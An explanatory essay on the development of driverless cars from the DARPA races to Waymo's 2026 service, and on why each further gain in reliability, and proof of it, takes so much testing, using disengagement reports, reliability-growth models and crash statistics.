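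The team noticed that these phantom obstacles mostly came from comparing points the lasers had measured at different moments, because the tilt error drifts over time. They changed the rule for declaring an obstacle so that it allowed for more error when more time had passed between two measurements. This added several settings. To choose them, the team had a person drive over clear ground, labelled everything under the wheels as drivable and strips on either side as obstacles, and had a program search for the settings that best reproduced those labels. On separate test data, the share of drivable ground marked as obstacles fell from 12.6% to 0.002%.

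The lasers could detect obstacles only about 22 metres ahead, which was far enough for 25 mph, but the team estimated from the 2004 course that it would need 35 mph. The camera had a longer range, but its images alone didn't show what was drivable, since a road's colour changes with the surface, the light and the dust on the lens. So the software learned the colours of a patch of ground that the lasers had just found to be clear, and looked for the same colours up to about 70 metres ahead. It relearned continuously, and adapted from tarmac to grass in under a second.

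Stanley's team used the camera only to set the speed, not to steer, because a system that has just learned the colour of tarmac will classify grass as undrivable even when the car could cross it. If the camera detected no clear path within 40 metres, the car slowed to 25 mph and relied on its lasers. Thrun and colleagues estimate that without the camera Stanley would have taken about 7 hours 5 minutes and might have lost to Carnegie Mellon.

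Testing improved Stanley quickly. In December 2004 the car averaged about 1 mile between catastrophic failures, which the team defined as failures that required a human driver to intervene. In July 2005 it averaged 20 miles, and it then drove its last 418 miles before the qualifying event without a failure. That did not prove Stanley could reliably finish the course, because a car that failed on average once every 139 miles, about the length of the course, would still have a 5% chance of driving 418 miles without a failure.

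Stanley also needed some luck during the race. Its laser data stalled 17 times, for up to 1.1 seconds, and the resulting timing errors created phantom obstacles. Four times the car swerved noticeably to avoid them, and once it drove onto the roadside bank, which happened to be drivable.

### What the races left out

The other robots were the only things moving on the desert course. When Stanley caught up with the car ahead, officials stopped that car so that Stanley only had to pass a stationary vehicle. Thrun and colleagues write that Stanley could not drive in traffic. It also couldn't tell tall grass from rocks.

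The Urban Challenge added traffic, and its eleven robots had to follow California's traffic rules while sharing the streets with about three dozen conventional cars. Thrun's later review of the races, *Toward Robotic Cars*, explains what his team changed for Junior, the car that came second. Stanley's lasers and camera all faced forward, but Junior needed a view in every direction, so its main sensor was a laser that spun ten times a second and scanned 64 lines at once. The software compared successive scans to find moving objects. If a spot was empty in one scan and occupied in the next, the new object might be a car, and the software tracked it.

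Junior also had to determine which lane it was in. Satellite positioning can be out by a metre or more, which is enough to put a car in the wrong lane. Painted lines reflect laser light differently from tarmac, so Junior could match the lines its lasers detected to the lines on its map. In one example, this matching cut the error from about a metre to a few centimetres.

However, DARPA had supplied the map, and the site was closed to the public, with no pedestrians. *Toward Robotic Cars* adds that none of the races tested how a robot copes with changes to a road, such as a construction zone blocking a lane. Thrun thought the main elements of autonomous driving were in place by then, but the cars were "still far too unreliable for practical use" and every component had to become orders of magnitude more reliable.

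### From Google's project to Phoenix

Google co-founder Larry Page was in the crowd when Stanley won. Thrun recalls in *DARPA's Impact on AI* that Page later persuaded him to start Google's self-driving car project, and that most of the early team had competed in the races. They included Chris Urmson, who had directed Carnegie Mellon's winning team in 2007, and Michael Montemerlo, who had led Stanley's software. The project began in 2009 and became the company Waymo in 2016.

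The cars were soon good enough to impress experts. Brooks rode in one in 2012, onto Highway 101 and safely back to the office. Andrej Karpathy, who later led development of Tesla's self-driving software, rode in one around Palo Alto in about 2014. In an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he remembered the ride as perfect and said he had thought at the time that the technology was very close.

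In October 2015 a blind man, Steve Mahan, rode alone through Austin, Texas, in a Google car with no steering wheel or pedals. It was the first time the project had carried a member of the public on public roads without a driver. Paid service began in December 2018 in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona, though most rides still had a safety driver in the car. On 8 October 2020, exactly fifteen years after Stanley's win, Waymo began offering the general public rides with no staff on board in part of the Phoenix area.

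The engineering changed in several ways between the races and Phoenix, starting with maps. No agency would give Google a file of every lane and traffic light, so its staff drove the streets beforehand, recorded them with lasers and labelled what they found. The car could then compare its sensor readings with the map. This moved much of the work from the moment of driving to the months before it, but Google had to map each new area and keep the map current.

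The sensors still covered every direction, as Junior's had, but became cheaper. Waymo began designing its own lasers and said in 2017 that this had cut the cost of the main one by about 90%.

Perception was a harder problem. Junior could detect moving objects and roughly estimate their height, but a car in a city has to distinguish a cyclist from a child or a plastic bag, because each will move differently. From the early 2010s, researchers got much better at recognising objects by training neural networks, programs that learn from large numbers of labelled examples. These networks work less well on things that were rare in their training examples. Drago Anguelov, then Waymo's head of research, said in a 2021 talk that getting machine learning to handle cases with almost no examples was still an open research problem. Waymo therefore combined learned components with rules based on its engineers'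 knowledge of driving.

Simulation let engineers test their software on rare events. Stanley's team could already replay recorded sensor data through new software, but a replay can't show what would have happened if the car had braked earlier, because the other road users in a recording don't react to the change. In a simulator, the other cars and pedestrians can respond. Engineers can take one awkward junction from a real drive, change the speeds and positions of everyone in it, and run thousands of versions overnight.

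A passenger might have noticed little difference between a good ride in 2014 and one in 2020. Most of the work in between went into fixing failures that either passenger was unlikely to see. Karpathy calls this work a "march of nines".

### The service in late 2026

Waymo now adds cities much faster than it opened the first. In July 2026 it announced that it would remove the human supervisors from its cars in four more cities (Holt, 2026, *Waymo will soon go fully autonomous in four more cities*). By 1 September it had opened rides to the public in three of them, Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing the total to 14 cities (Holt, 2026, *Waymo robotaxi rides are now open to the public*). Waymo says that by mid-October it had had hundreds of thousands of riders across San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa.

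Waymo is also expanding its existing service areas. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) describes an expansion planned to take one week in late October, with new coverage in places including Los Angeles's South Bay and the east side of Orlando.

The best figures on use come from California, where companies must report their rides to the state's Public Utilities Commission. Hubbard calculates from these reports that Waymo gave about 357,000 driverless rides a week in California in September 2026. That was its busiest month in the state, with 50% more rides than in September 2025. Its third-quarter total was 4.08 million rides, 3% fewer than in the second quarter.

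Waymo's weekly rides in California averaged about 315,000 in June and 288,000 in July and August, then jumped in September. The summer dip coincided with a pause in freeway driving. Waymo stopped driving on freeways on 19 May, which Brooks attributes to safety incidents, and began to return at the end of July. Hubbard thinks the pause may explain the dip, but there isn't enough data to tell.

Dickmanns started with freeways because they were the easiest roads, and Thrun's review predicted that cars would take over there first, but Waymo opened city streets to the public years before freeways. The likely reason is the removal of the safety driver. The best road for a car with a safety driver is the one where it makes the fewest mistakes, but once the driver is gone, it also matters what the car can do when it can't handle a situation. It can usually slow down and stop on a city street, whereas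 a car that stops in a freeway lane is itself a hazard.

Waymo's cars still get help from people. In the third quarter, its remote staff assisted stopped cars in California 161,824 times, or about 4 times per 100 rides. Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in that time, so they got this help about once every 206 miles. Some of these stops happened while the car was empty, and some rides may have had several, so at least 96% of rides went without this help.

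These stops are very different from the failures that Stanley's team counted, in which the safety driver had to grab the controls. A Waymo car typically stops and waits for advice. The count of stops may miss advice that staff give to a moving car. The rate was 4.9 stops per 1,000 miles in both the second and third quarters, so the cars did not become more self-sufficient over that short period, and the remote team's work grew with the miles driven.

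### Waymo's rivals

A large service area doesn't mean that the taxis in it are driverless. Lambert puts Tesla's zone in Houston at about 250 square miles, roughly what Waymo was adding in that October week. But Brooks wrote in mid-2026 that every Tesla taxi had a human driver either in it or following right behind in another car. By his account, Tesla had not yet reached the point that Waymo reached in Phoenix in 2020.

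Zoox, which Amazon owns, has gone further in one respect by building a vehicle with no steering wheel and no driving seat for staff. But Brooks describes its San Francisco service area as much smaller than Waymo's and still not really open to the public.

The Chinese company Baidu is the closest to Waymo in scale. It reported that its Apollo Go service provided 3.1 million rides with no staff in the car in the third quarter of 2025.

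### How long it took

| Start event | Finish event | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Dickmanns's van first drives itself (1986) | Driverless rides open to the public in Phoenix (October 2020) | About 34 years |
| VaMP and Navlab 5 long-distance drives (1995) | Phoenix, October 2020 | About 25 years |
| Stanley wins in the desert (October 2005) | First public ride with nobody at the wheel (October 2015) | 10 years |
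| Stanley wins in the desert | Paid service, mostly with safety drivers (December 2018) | 13 years 2 months |
| Stanley wins in the desert | Phoenix, October 2020 | 15 years |
| Urban Challenge (November 2007) | Phoenix, October 2020 | 12 years 11 months |
| Google's project starts (2009) | Phoenix, October 2020 | Nearly 12 years |
| Karpathy's ride (about 2014) | Phoenix, October 2020 | About 6 years |
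| Stanley wins in the desert | Waymo open in 14 cities (September 2026) | 20 years 11 months |

The 15 years from the desert race to driverless taxis in Phoenix combine two different kinds of work. Stanley demonstrated high-speed driving on an empty track, whereas a taxi has to carry passengers around ordinary streets. A car that could do that with a safety driver ready to take over existed by 2012 or 2014. So it took roughly seven to nine years to get from the desert race to a convincing demonstration of a taxi's job, and another six to eight to do it without the safety driver.

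The shorter of these two periods is the better comparison for a technique that already works in realistic demonstrations, and the longer one is better for a technique that has so far worked only on a simplified version of its task.

The 1980s starting date deserves less weight because much of the wait from 1986 was for better computers and sensors, which other industries were developing anyway. Dickmanns's vans showed that a computer could follow a lane, but computers at the time were far too slow for city traffic, and DARPA's own programme had ended by 1988.

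### Has it arrived?

Brooks argues that driverless cars have not reached the goal he and others had in mind in 2018. Companies were promising cars that drove themselves, he says, and Waymo only appears to have delivered them. He counts three groups of people who support the cars: customer agents who talk to passengers, other staff who can send the car commands, such as to ignore a dead traffic light during a power cut, and gig workers who come out to do things like shut a door left open.

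Brooks's other objection is that the fleet is still tiny yet causes trouble in San Francisco. He blames it for traffic jams that lasted hours across the north of the city on 4 July 2026. He also describes a ride that, according to the app, would take him home. The car left him somewhere else, even after he spent more than 20 minutes on the line with customer support.

Karpathy largely agrees. In the 2025 interview, he said that the industry had in some sense moved the driver out of sight rather than removed him. He also said that he knew nothing specific about Waymo's system, so this is an informed guess. He would consider self-driving to have arrived when it operates at such a scale that people no longer need a driving licence.

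The opposing argument is that Waymo gave more than four million rides in one state in three months with nobody at the wheel, and that its service was open to the public in 14 cities. If remote staff were doing the driving, Waymo would need a very large number of them.

The California data allow a rough check. The 161,824 stops average about 1,760 a day, or 73 an hour. Assuming each took five minutes of one person's time, about six people would be busy at a time, on average, for a service giving some 44,000 rides a day. The true number on duty must be higher to cover busy periods and the jobs this count leaves out, but even 60 people would be far too few to drive the cars.

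An average of this kind can hide the worst days, though. Human drivers get confused at dead traffic lights individually, but when the power fails across a district, every driverless car there may need help at once, and a remote team large enough for a normal afternoon will be too small. Brooks's point about remote staff is strongest in this case, and it bears more on whether the service keeps working when many cars meet the same problem at once than on whether the cars can drive.

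In 2018 Brooks predicted that driverless taxis, by which he meant cars with no human help, would not reach 50 large US cities before 2028. He has since relaxed that definition and says he will count services like Waymo's towards the total, but still not any with a safety driver in either front seat.

That is a sensible standard for dependable use, because remote advice doesn't matter to a passenger as long as the car arrives safely. By this standard, driverless taxis reached dependable use in part of Phoenix in 2020 or soon after, and have since spread to parts of other cities, though a company can also lose ground, as the freeway pause showed. No car can yet go wherever a human driver can without remote staff, more than 21 years after the 2005 race.

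## Why each further gain in reliability takes so long

Karpathy had a perfect ride in a self-driving car in about 2014, some six years before Waymo offered the public rides with nobody at the wheel. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he tells Patel that such waits happen because every nine of reliability takes the same amount of work. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first nine, and reaching the second, 99%, takes as much work again. Karpathy led Tesla's self-driving software for about five years and guesses that the team gained two or three nines in that time.

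If a team does the same amount of work each year, every nine also takes the same time, *T*. The failure rate then falls as

failure rate after *t* years = starting failure rate × 10^(−*t*/*T*)

Gaining two or three nines of reliability in five years means that each nine, a tenfold cut in the failure rate, takes about 1.7 to 2.5 years (*T*). If *T* is two years, a system that fails on one task in 10 would fail on one in 100 after two years and one in 10,000 after six.

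Under this formula, the failure rate keeps halving about every seven months, so progress never slows down. The wait is long because a demonstration starts several nines short of what the job needs. Karpathy says the gap is widest where failure does the most harm, and he includes production software as well as driving, because one mistake can leak millions of people's Social Security numbers. But the formula is one experienced engineer's rule of thumb. He offers no measurements, and he wasn't sure whether Tesla had gained two nines or three.

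### Common failures and rare ones

Common failures show up first, so engineers fix them first. What remains is a great many kinds of rare failure, each of which adds almost nothing to the total. Suppose that the prescription reader from the earlier example misreads 1,000 of every 10,000 prescriptions, for these invented reasons:

| Cause | Number of separate causes | Misreadings from each, per 10,000 prescriptions | Total |
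|---|---|---|---|
| Faint ink | 1 | 500 | 500 |
| Drug names that look alike | 1 | 250 | 250 |
| Crossed-out doses | 1 | 150 | 150 |
| Doctors' private abbreviations | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Oddities, such as a coffee ring around a digit | 5,000 | 0.01 | 50 |

Three fixes remove 900 of the 1,000 misreadings, which adds one nine of reliability. To add the next nine, the engineers have to cut the remaining 100 misreadings to 10 by fixing all 50 abbreviations and 4,000 of the 5,000 oddities. Each oddity appears about once in a million prescriptions, so it will also take them a long time to discover most of them.

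In 1984 Edward Adams of IBM published a study of software errors that customers had reported between 1975 and 1980. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reports that about a third of the faults he studied each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Customers could encounter such rare faults because many machines ran the same program. Among a thousand machines, a 5,000-year fault would cause an error about every five years.

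Ladkin (2005), in *Taking Software Seriously*, instead writes that a third of the customers' *reports* concerned these very rare faults, and infers that testing can find only the faults behind two-thirds of failures. That would be much more worrying, since a third of a program's faults can easily cause far less than a third of its failures. Littlewood and Strigini's version is more consistent with Fenton and Neil (1999), who cite Adams in *Software metrics* for the finding that a small proportion of faults causes most failures in use.

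Littlewood and Strigini also followed a military-style command and control program as its developers fixed each fault that testing revealed. After 40 failures and 6,380 units of running time, they estimated that the program would run for 289 units on average before failing again. After 130 failures and 74,364 units, the estimate was 1,054. Total testing time had grown nearly 12-fold, while the estimated time to the next failure had grown less than 4-fold. This is one program, but the researchers say they consistently saw the same diminishing returns in their other work.

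All this assumes that engineers fix rare failures one at a time, but Patel suggested to Karpathy that newer AI may not require this. He argued that self-driving teams spent much of their decade on basic perception and common sense, whereas a current model can interpret someone waving cars down the road without special training. In the invented example, a model that had learned a lot about medicine might fix thousands of rare failures at once. Karpathy doubted how much models can gain without extra work, because language models still have many gaps. DeepSeek's results partly support both views. Reinforcement learning improved R1-Zero on a whole range of competition problems at once, but only by about 0.6 of a nine.

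### How much testing a nine costs

Engineers had measured diminishing returns in machinery decades earlier. In 1964 J. T. Duane plotted failure rates against total test time for equipment that, according to SaRS, the Safety and Reliability Society, included aircraft generators and a jet engine. With logarithmic scales on both axes, the points fell roughly on straight lines, which means that

failure rate = *k* × *t*^(−*a*)

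Here *t* is the total amount of testing so far rather than calendar time, *k* sets the starting level, and *a* sets how quickly reliability improves with testing. Larry Crow later gave the model a statistical form. *Power law (Duane) model*, from the US standards agency NIST, puts *a* between 0.3 and 0.6 for typical industrial tests. In its worked example, a system failed ten times in 1,500 hours. The fitted *a* was 0.52, and by the end of the test the estimated time between failures was 310 hours. Because there were only ten failures, the 80% confidence interval was wide, from 158 to 549 hours.

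To gain another nine of reliability, a team has to multiply its total testing by 10^(1/*a*). That multiple is 100 when *a* is 0.5, about 46 at the top of NIST's range for *a*, and over 2,000 at the bottom. Littlewood and Strigini's program works out to an *a* of about 0.53, which means roughly 80 times the testing for each nine.

Karpathy's rule and Duane's can both hold only if testing grows exponentially. To gain a nine every *T* years, a team must multiply its total testing by 10^(1/*a*) in that time. With *a* = 0.5 and *T* = 2, a team that had driven 10,000 test miles would need a total of 1 million after two years, 100 million after four and 10 billion after six.

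A self-driving car company can keep increasing its test miles for a while by expanding from a few cars to a fleet, and it can also run simulations. Waymo (2019) reported more than 7 billion simulated miles by the end of 2018, against just over 10 million on real roads. But simulated miles are only as useful as the events in them, and a simulator won't include a kind of accident that nobody has recorded or thought of.

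A third result helps to connect the two rules. Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, start from individual faults:

1. A fault that causes failures at a rate λ stays hidden through *t* hours of running with probability e^(−λ*t*).
2. If engineers fix each fault the first time it shows, the fault's expected contribution to the failure rate after *t* hours is λe^(−λ*t*).
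3. This is largest when λ = 1/*t*, because more frequent faults have probably gone by then and rarer ones do little harm. Its value there is 1/(e*t*).
4. A program that began with *N* faults therefore has an expected failure rate of at most *N*/(e*t*).

After 10,000 hours of running, a program with 100 faults should fail no more than about once every 270 hours, however common or rare the faults were. This maximum failure rate falls tenfold when running time rises tenfold, as in a power law with *a* = 1.

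Bishop and Bloomfield then consider faults spread evenly on a logarithmic scale of failure rates, with as many causing a failure every 10 to 100 hours as every 100 to 1,000 hours. Each further nine then takes the same number of fixes but ten times as much running time as the one before. So Karpathy could be right that the work per nine is constant, if the work means making fixes, even though the wait for the next fault to appear keeps growing.

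The proof also requires that fixes add no new faults and that people keep using the program in the same way. Real projects often break both conditions, which may partly explain why measured values of *a* are usually well below 1.

Improvement can also stop. Jones, in *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing*, examined 14 sets of failure times, mostly from US military handbooks. In nine of them, the failure rate dropped quickly over the first few failures and then levelled off, typically at 10% to 20% of where it started, a gain of one nine at most. Four sets showed no improvement. The sets are small, with between 7 and 56 failures each, and a flat failure rate may just mean that the testers were counting failures without fixing the causes. *A Misperception in Reliability Growth Modelling* fits a power law to the set with 56 failures and gets an *a* of 0.28. At that value, gaining another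 nine takes about 3,400 times as much testing, progress so slow that a project manager could hardly distinguish it from no improvement.

### Waymo's record in California

Driverless cars offer a rough test of both rules. Companies that test them in California have had to report every "disengagement". WonderHowTo's *2016 Disengagement Reports Show Waymo Absolutely Crushing the Competition* explains the term as a switch out of self-driving mode because the technology failed or because the test driver had to take over immediately for safety. The table gives Waymo's figures for nine of the years from 2015 to 2025.

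| Year | Disengagements per 1,000 miles | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.8 | 1,250 |
| 2016 | 0.2 | 5,000 |
| 2017 | 0.18 | 5,595 |
| 2018 | 0.09 | 11,017 |
| 2019 | 0.076 | about 13,200 |
| 2020 | 0.033 | 29,945 |
| 2021 | 0.13 | about 8,000 |
| 2023 | 0.058 | 17,311 |
| 2025 | 0.052 | 19,234 |

The constant-time rule fits Waymo's record fairly well up to 2020. Waymo gained about 1.4 nines in five years, or one every 3.6 years, and each year's figure is within about a factor of two of that trend. Then the rate got almost four times worse in one year. IDTechEx, a market research firm, links this to Waymo moving much more of its testing to San Francisco, which has dense traffic, cyclists and pedestrians. By 2025 the rate had still not returned to its 2020 level.

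Over the longer run, the power law comes much closer to Waymo's results. Waymo had driven just over 10 million road miles by the end of 2018. By its own count, it had driven 170.7 million without a driver by December 2025, so its total had grown at least 17-fold. Waymo reported 19,234 miles per disengagement in 2025. Starting from the 2018 disengagement rate, a power law with *a* = 0.5 predicts about 45,000, and one with *a* = 0.3 predicts about 26,000. Adding a nine of reliability every 2.5 years, the slow end of Karpathy's range for Tesla, would have given about 7 million.

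This is only weak evidence for or against either rule, because the test conditions kept changing. Both rules apply to a system whose task stays the same, but Waymo says it actively looks for places that are difficult for its cars. Bishop and Bloomfield describe a similar pattern in telephone exchanges, which became less reliable after long use, apparently because engineers were installing them at new sites where customers used them differently. A company whose cars are improving can report the same reliability figure for years if it keeps moving them to harder streets.

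The reports also leave out the cars that work best. According to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026), companies don't have to report disengagements for cars running under deployment permits, which cover commercial services. Waymo's 2025 figure therefore covers only its 3.3 million test miles.

Comparisons between companies are even worse. The Robot Report notes that each company decides what counts as a disengagement, and Brad Templeton's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* adds that some disengagements matter far more than others. Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go 700 Miles* lists 60,682 miles per disengagement for Zoox in 2025, three times Waymo's figure, although Zoox had a much smaller public service. Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Mixed Messages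 on MaaS Market Readiness* records that Waymo's rival Cruise had no disengagements in 2023. That October, one of Cruise's driverless cars dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street, and California suspended the company's permits.

Most companies that test driverless cars, including Waymo and Cruise, have called the disengagement reports misleading, according to The Robot Report. In February 2026 the DMV proposed replacing disengagement counts with counts of more specific events, such as hard braking, system failures and driverless cars that get stuck.

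### How errors multiply over many steps

A system must be more reliable at each step of a long task than of a short one to succeed as often. In the toy model of written reasoning, where one wrong step ruins the result, a system that gets 99% of steps right completes a 100-step task only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | practically 0% |
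| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The same percentages recur along the diagonals because a task ten times as long needs one more nine of reliability per step to succeed as often. If adding a nine takes 100 times as much testing, then so does moving from 100-step tasks to 1,000-step tasks at the same success rate.

The table underestimates how many tasks a system completes when its errors cluster in certain tasks. Suppose a system is perfect on half of its tasks and gets 98% of steps right on the other half. It still averages 99% per step, but it completes 57% of 100-step tasks because it never fails on the easier half.

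A bigger objection is that a system can recover from a wrong step if it notices the mistake and goes back. R1-Zero learned to do this, writing "wait" and reconsidering its work. In the ideal case, the system recognises every wrong step, undoes it and tries again until it gets the step right. At 99% accuracy per step, a 100-step task then takes about 101 step attempts on average and always succeeds. The success rate rises from 37% to 100% for about 1% more work, with no improvement in first-try accuracy.

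Real checking is less reliable, and it can fail in two ways. Let *e* be the chance of an error at each step, *c* the share of errors that the system catches and repairs, and *d* the chance that it "corrects" a step that was right and spoils it. The error rate per step after checking is

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*d*

If a system gets 1% of steps wrong (*e* = 1%), corrects 90% of those errors (*c* = 90%) and makes no false corrections, its per-step reliability rises from 99% to 99.9%, and it completes the 100-step task 90% of the time. But if it also changes one correct step in 200 to a wrong one, success drops to 55%.

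A second check that caught nine in ten of the remaining errors would raise reliability from, say, 99% to 99.9%. But it has to catch errors the first check missed, and a system that checks its own work tends to miss the same errors each time. A travel agent program that misreads "Friday AM" when it books a flight will probably misread it again when it reviews the booking. An outside check, such as running code to see whether it works, doesn't depend on the program's reading of its own output.

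The system must also be able to undo its mistakes. A model writing a mathematical proof can delete a bad line and try again, but an agent that has sent a payment may not get the money back. Most driving mistakes are also hard to undo. Waymo's cars can avoid a possible error by stopping to wait for remote staff, which causes only a delay, but this works only if the car detects the problem in time. A car that detects half a second too late that it has mispredicted a cyclist's path can't go back and try again.

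## What a working system still needs: proof, checking, cost and permission

Before a driverless car can drive unsupervised, its makers have to convince others that it is reliable. This is slow when failures are rare, because a system that almost never fails has to run for a long time before anyone can tell it apart from one that fails a little more often.

### How many clean trials it takes

Suppose a system fails on a share *F* of its trials, and one trial doesn't affect the next. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *F*)*ⁿ*. If that chance is only 5%, a clean run would be a surprise, and anyone who sees one can rule out a failure rate of *F* or worse with 95% confidence. Setting the chance to 0.05 and solving for *n* gives

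*n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *F*)

The top of this fraction is almost exactly −3, and when *F* is small the bottom is very close to −*F*, so *n* is about 3/*F*. This means that *n* trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is at most about 3/*n*, which is why Stanley's 418 miles without a failure proved so little.

Showing that an AI agent succeeds on 99.9% of its tasks takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and each additional nine, as in 99.99%, takes ten times as many. If an expert needs an hour to judge each result, 3,000 trials will fill more than a year and a half of that person's working time. A good agent can also easily fail the test. An agent that succeeds 99.95% of the time has half the permitted failure rate, but only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 tasks without a failure. Testers can decide beforehand to allow one failure, but they then need about 4,700 trials,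 and the same agent still has only a 32% chance of passing.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this reasoning to cars. About 1.09 people died per 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no deadlier, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to do that. Reported injuries were much more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so in two months the same fleet could drive the 3.9 million injury-free miles needed to show that driverless cars injure people no more often.

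The 275 million miles is a minimum because it assumes that nobody dies. If driverless cars instead killed people at a rate 20% below that of human drivers, a company would have to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That would take the 100 cars roughly 500 years. For a 5% improvement, the company would have to drive 215 billion miles.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone couldn't prove safety before release, and suggested that regulators would have to learn from pilot services. That is largely what happened. At its pace in California alone in the third quarter of 2026, Waymo would cover 275 million miles in about two years, but it could build up miles that quickly only because the public was already riding in its cars.

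### Why a new version partly resets the count

The RAND calculation assumes that the system and the way people use it stay the same, according to the software reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini, quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025). But in practice, companies update their software often, and Waymo keeps moving into new cities.

Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon, wants companies to "reset the odometer" on their safety data after each major update (Zipper, 2026, *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*). Updates can do harm. In December 2025 Waymo issued a recall because its cars kept driving past stopped school buses, and Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, suggested that a flawed update could be to blame. Waymo didn't directly address the suggestion. But restarting the count after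 each major update would discard a lot of good evidence, because an update will leave most of a car's behaviour on ordinary streets unchanged.

A study of breast cancer screening gives an idea of how much evidence about one version of a program still applies to the next. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of Transpara, a commercial program, on the same 117,709 Norwegian screening examinations. The program scores each examination from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. Of the 737 cancers that radiologists had found at screening, the old version gave the top score to 642 and the new one to 689. But the new version gave a lower score to 11 of the cancers that the old one had scored 10.

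The sample also included 200 interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings, either because the last screening missed them or because they developed after it. The update raised 23 of these to the top score and dropped 24 from it, so the total with the top score barely changed. Across all 937 cancers, the two versions disagreed about whether to give the top score in 116 cases, or 12%. A hospital that had tested the old version thoroughly would know a good deal about the new one, but it would need fresh evidence about roughly one cancer in eight, and it couldn't tell in advance which ones.

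Larsen's team could find this out at low cost from old mammograms because a mammogram doesn't react to the program that reads it. Other drivers react to what a self-driving car does, and a website may respond differently if an agent clicks a different button. Developers can learn less from old recordings of these systems, so they have to use simulation or run new trials.

### Waymo's crash record

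By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver across Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes with police-recorded crashes of ordinary passenger vehicles in the same areas. The figures for human drivers exclude freeways and give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, and injuries to anyone involved, including pedestrians and people in other cars.

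| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Airbag went off in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

People don't report every crash to the police, so Waymo raises the human figure for injuries to allow for the estimated 32% that go unreported. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%. The figure for serious injuries doesn't need this adjustment, but it is based on very few crashes. Waymo estimates that it had 55 fewer than human drivers would have had, or about 3 instead of 58. It also leaves a crash out of this count if it hasn't obtained the police report in time. If three crashes were missing from the count, including them would double Waymo's rate, though it would still be about 90% below the human rate.

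The reductions have held up as the service has grown. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an earlier study of 7.1 million Waymo miles that found 80% fewer injury crashes than among human drivers. This partly addresses the worry about updates, since Waymo changed its software many times between 7 million and 271 million miles. However, such a large total could still hide a few weeks of worse results after one faulty update.

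Nearly all of this analysis comes from Waymo. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* sides with the company against sceptics but accepts that outside researchers would be more credible. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, published an outside study, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, covering about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers reviewed the crash reports and kept only those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes.

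The results varied more by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the data covered few miles. The study relies on 64 driverless crashes and on the researchers' judgement of which ones a driver would have reported. Still, the close match with Waymo's own figure for injuries is reassuring.

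Waymo's remaining crashes are mostly of a kind its software can do little to prevent. It had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had 404. It had only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and these now make up about half of all its injury crashes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that it classed as serious, using a broader definition than Waymo's. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind.

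Nobody can yet say whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. The company doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because its cars have driven too few miles. Zipper reports a calculation by Matthew Raifman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, that Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles, or one per 64 million. That is worse than the American average of about one death per 80 million miles, though Waymo was not directly responsible for either crash.

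Two events are far too few to support that comparison. The 95% confidence interval runs from one fatal crash every 18 million miles to one every 525 million, so Waymo's true rate could be several times worse than average or several times better. The comparison is also unfair to Waymo because the two rates count crashes differently. If two ordinary cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, that counts as one crash in 200 miles. If a Waymo drives 100 miles and then hits an ordinary car, that counts as one crash in 100 miles, even though the Waymo crashes no more often than the ordinary cars do.

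Koopman estimates that a clear answer on deaths will take around 2 billion miles. Waymo drove about 100 million in the first half of 2026. At that pace it will reach that total in eight or nine years, or in a little over three if its annual mileage doubles every year.

Critics have other objections to the comparisons. Henry Liu, who directs the University of Michigan's vehicle research centre, points out that Waymo has mostly driven on streets with limits of 35 mph or less. Leaving freeways out of the human figures answers much of this objection, but it means the results don't cover freeway driving, which Waymo had to suspend in 2026. Koopman notes that the cars are often empty, so they have no passengers to injure. Waymo replies, convincingly, that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes fell by the same 82%.

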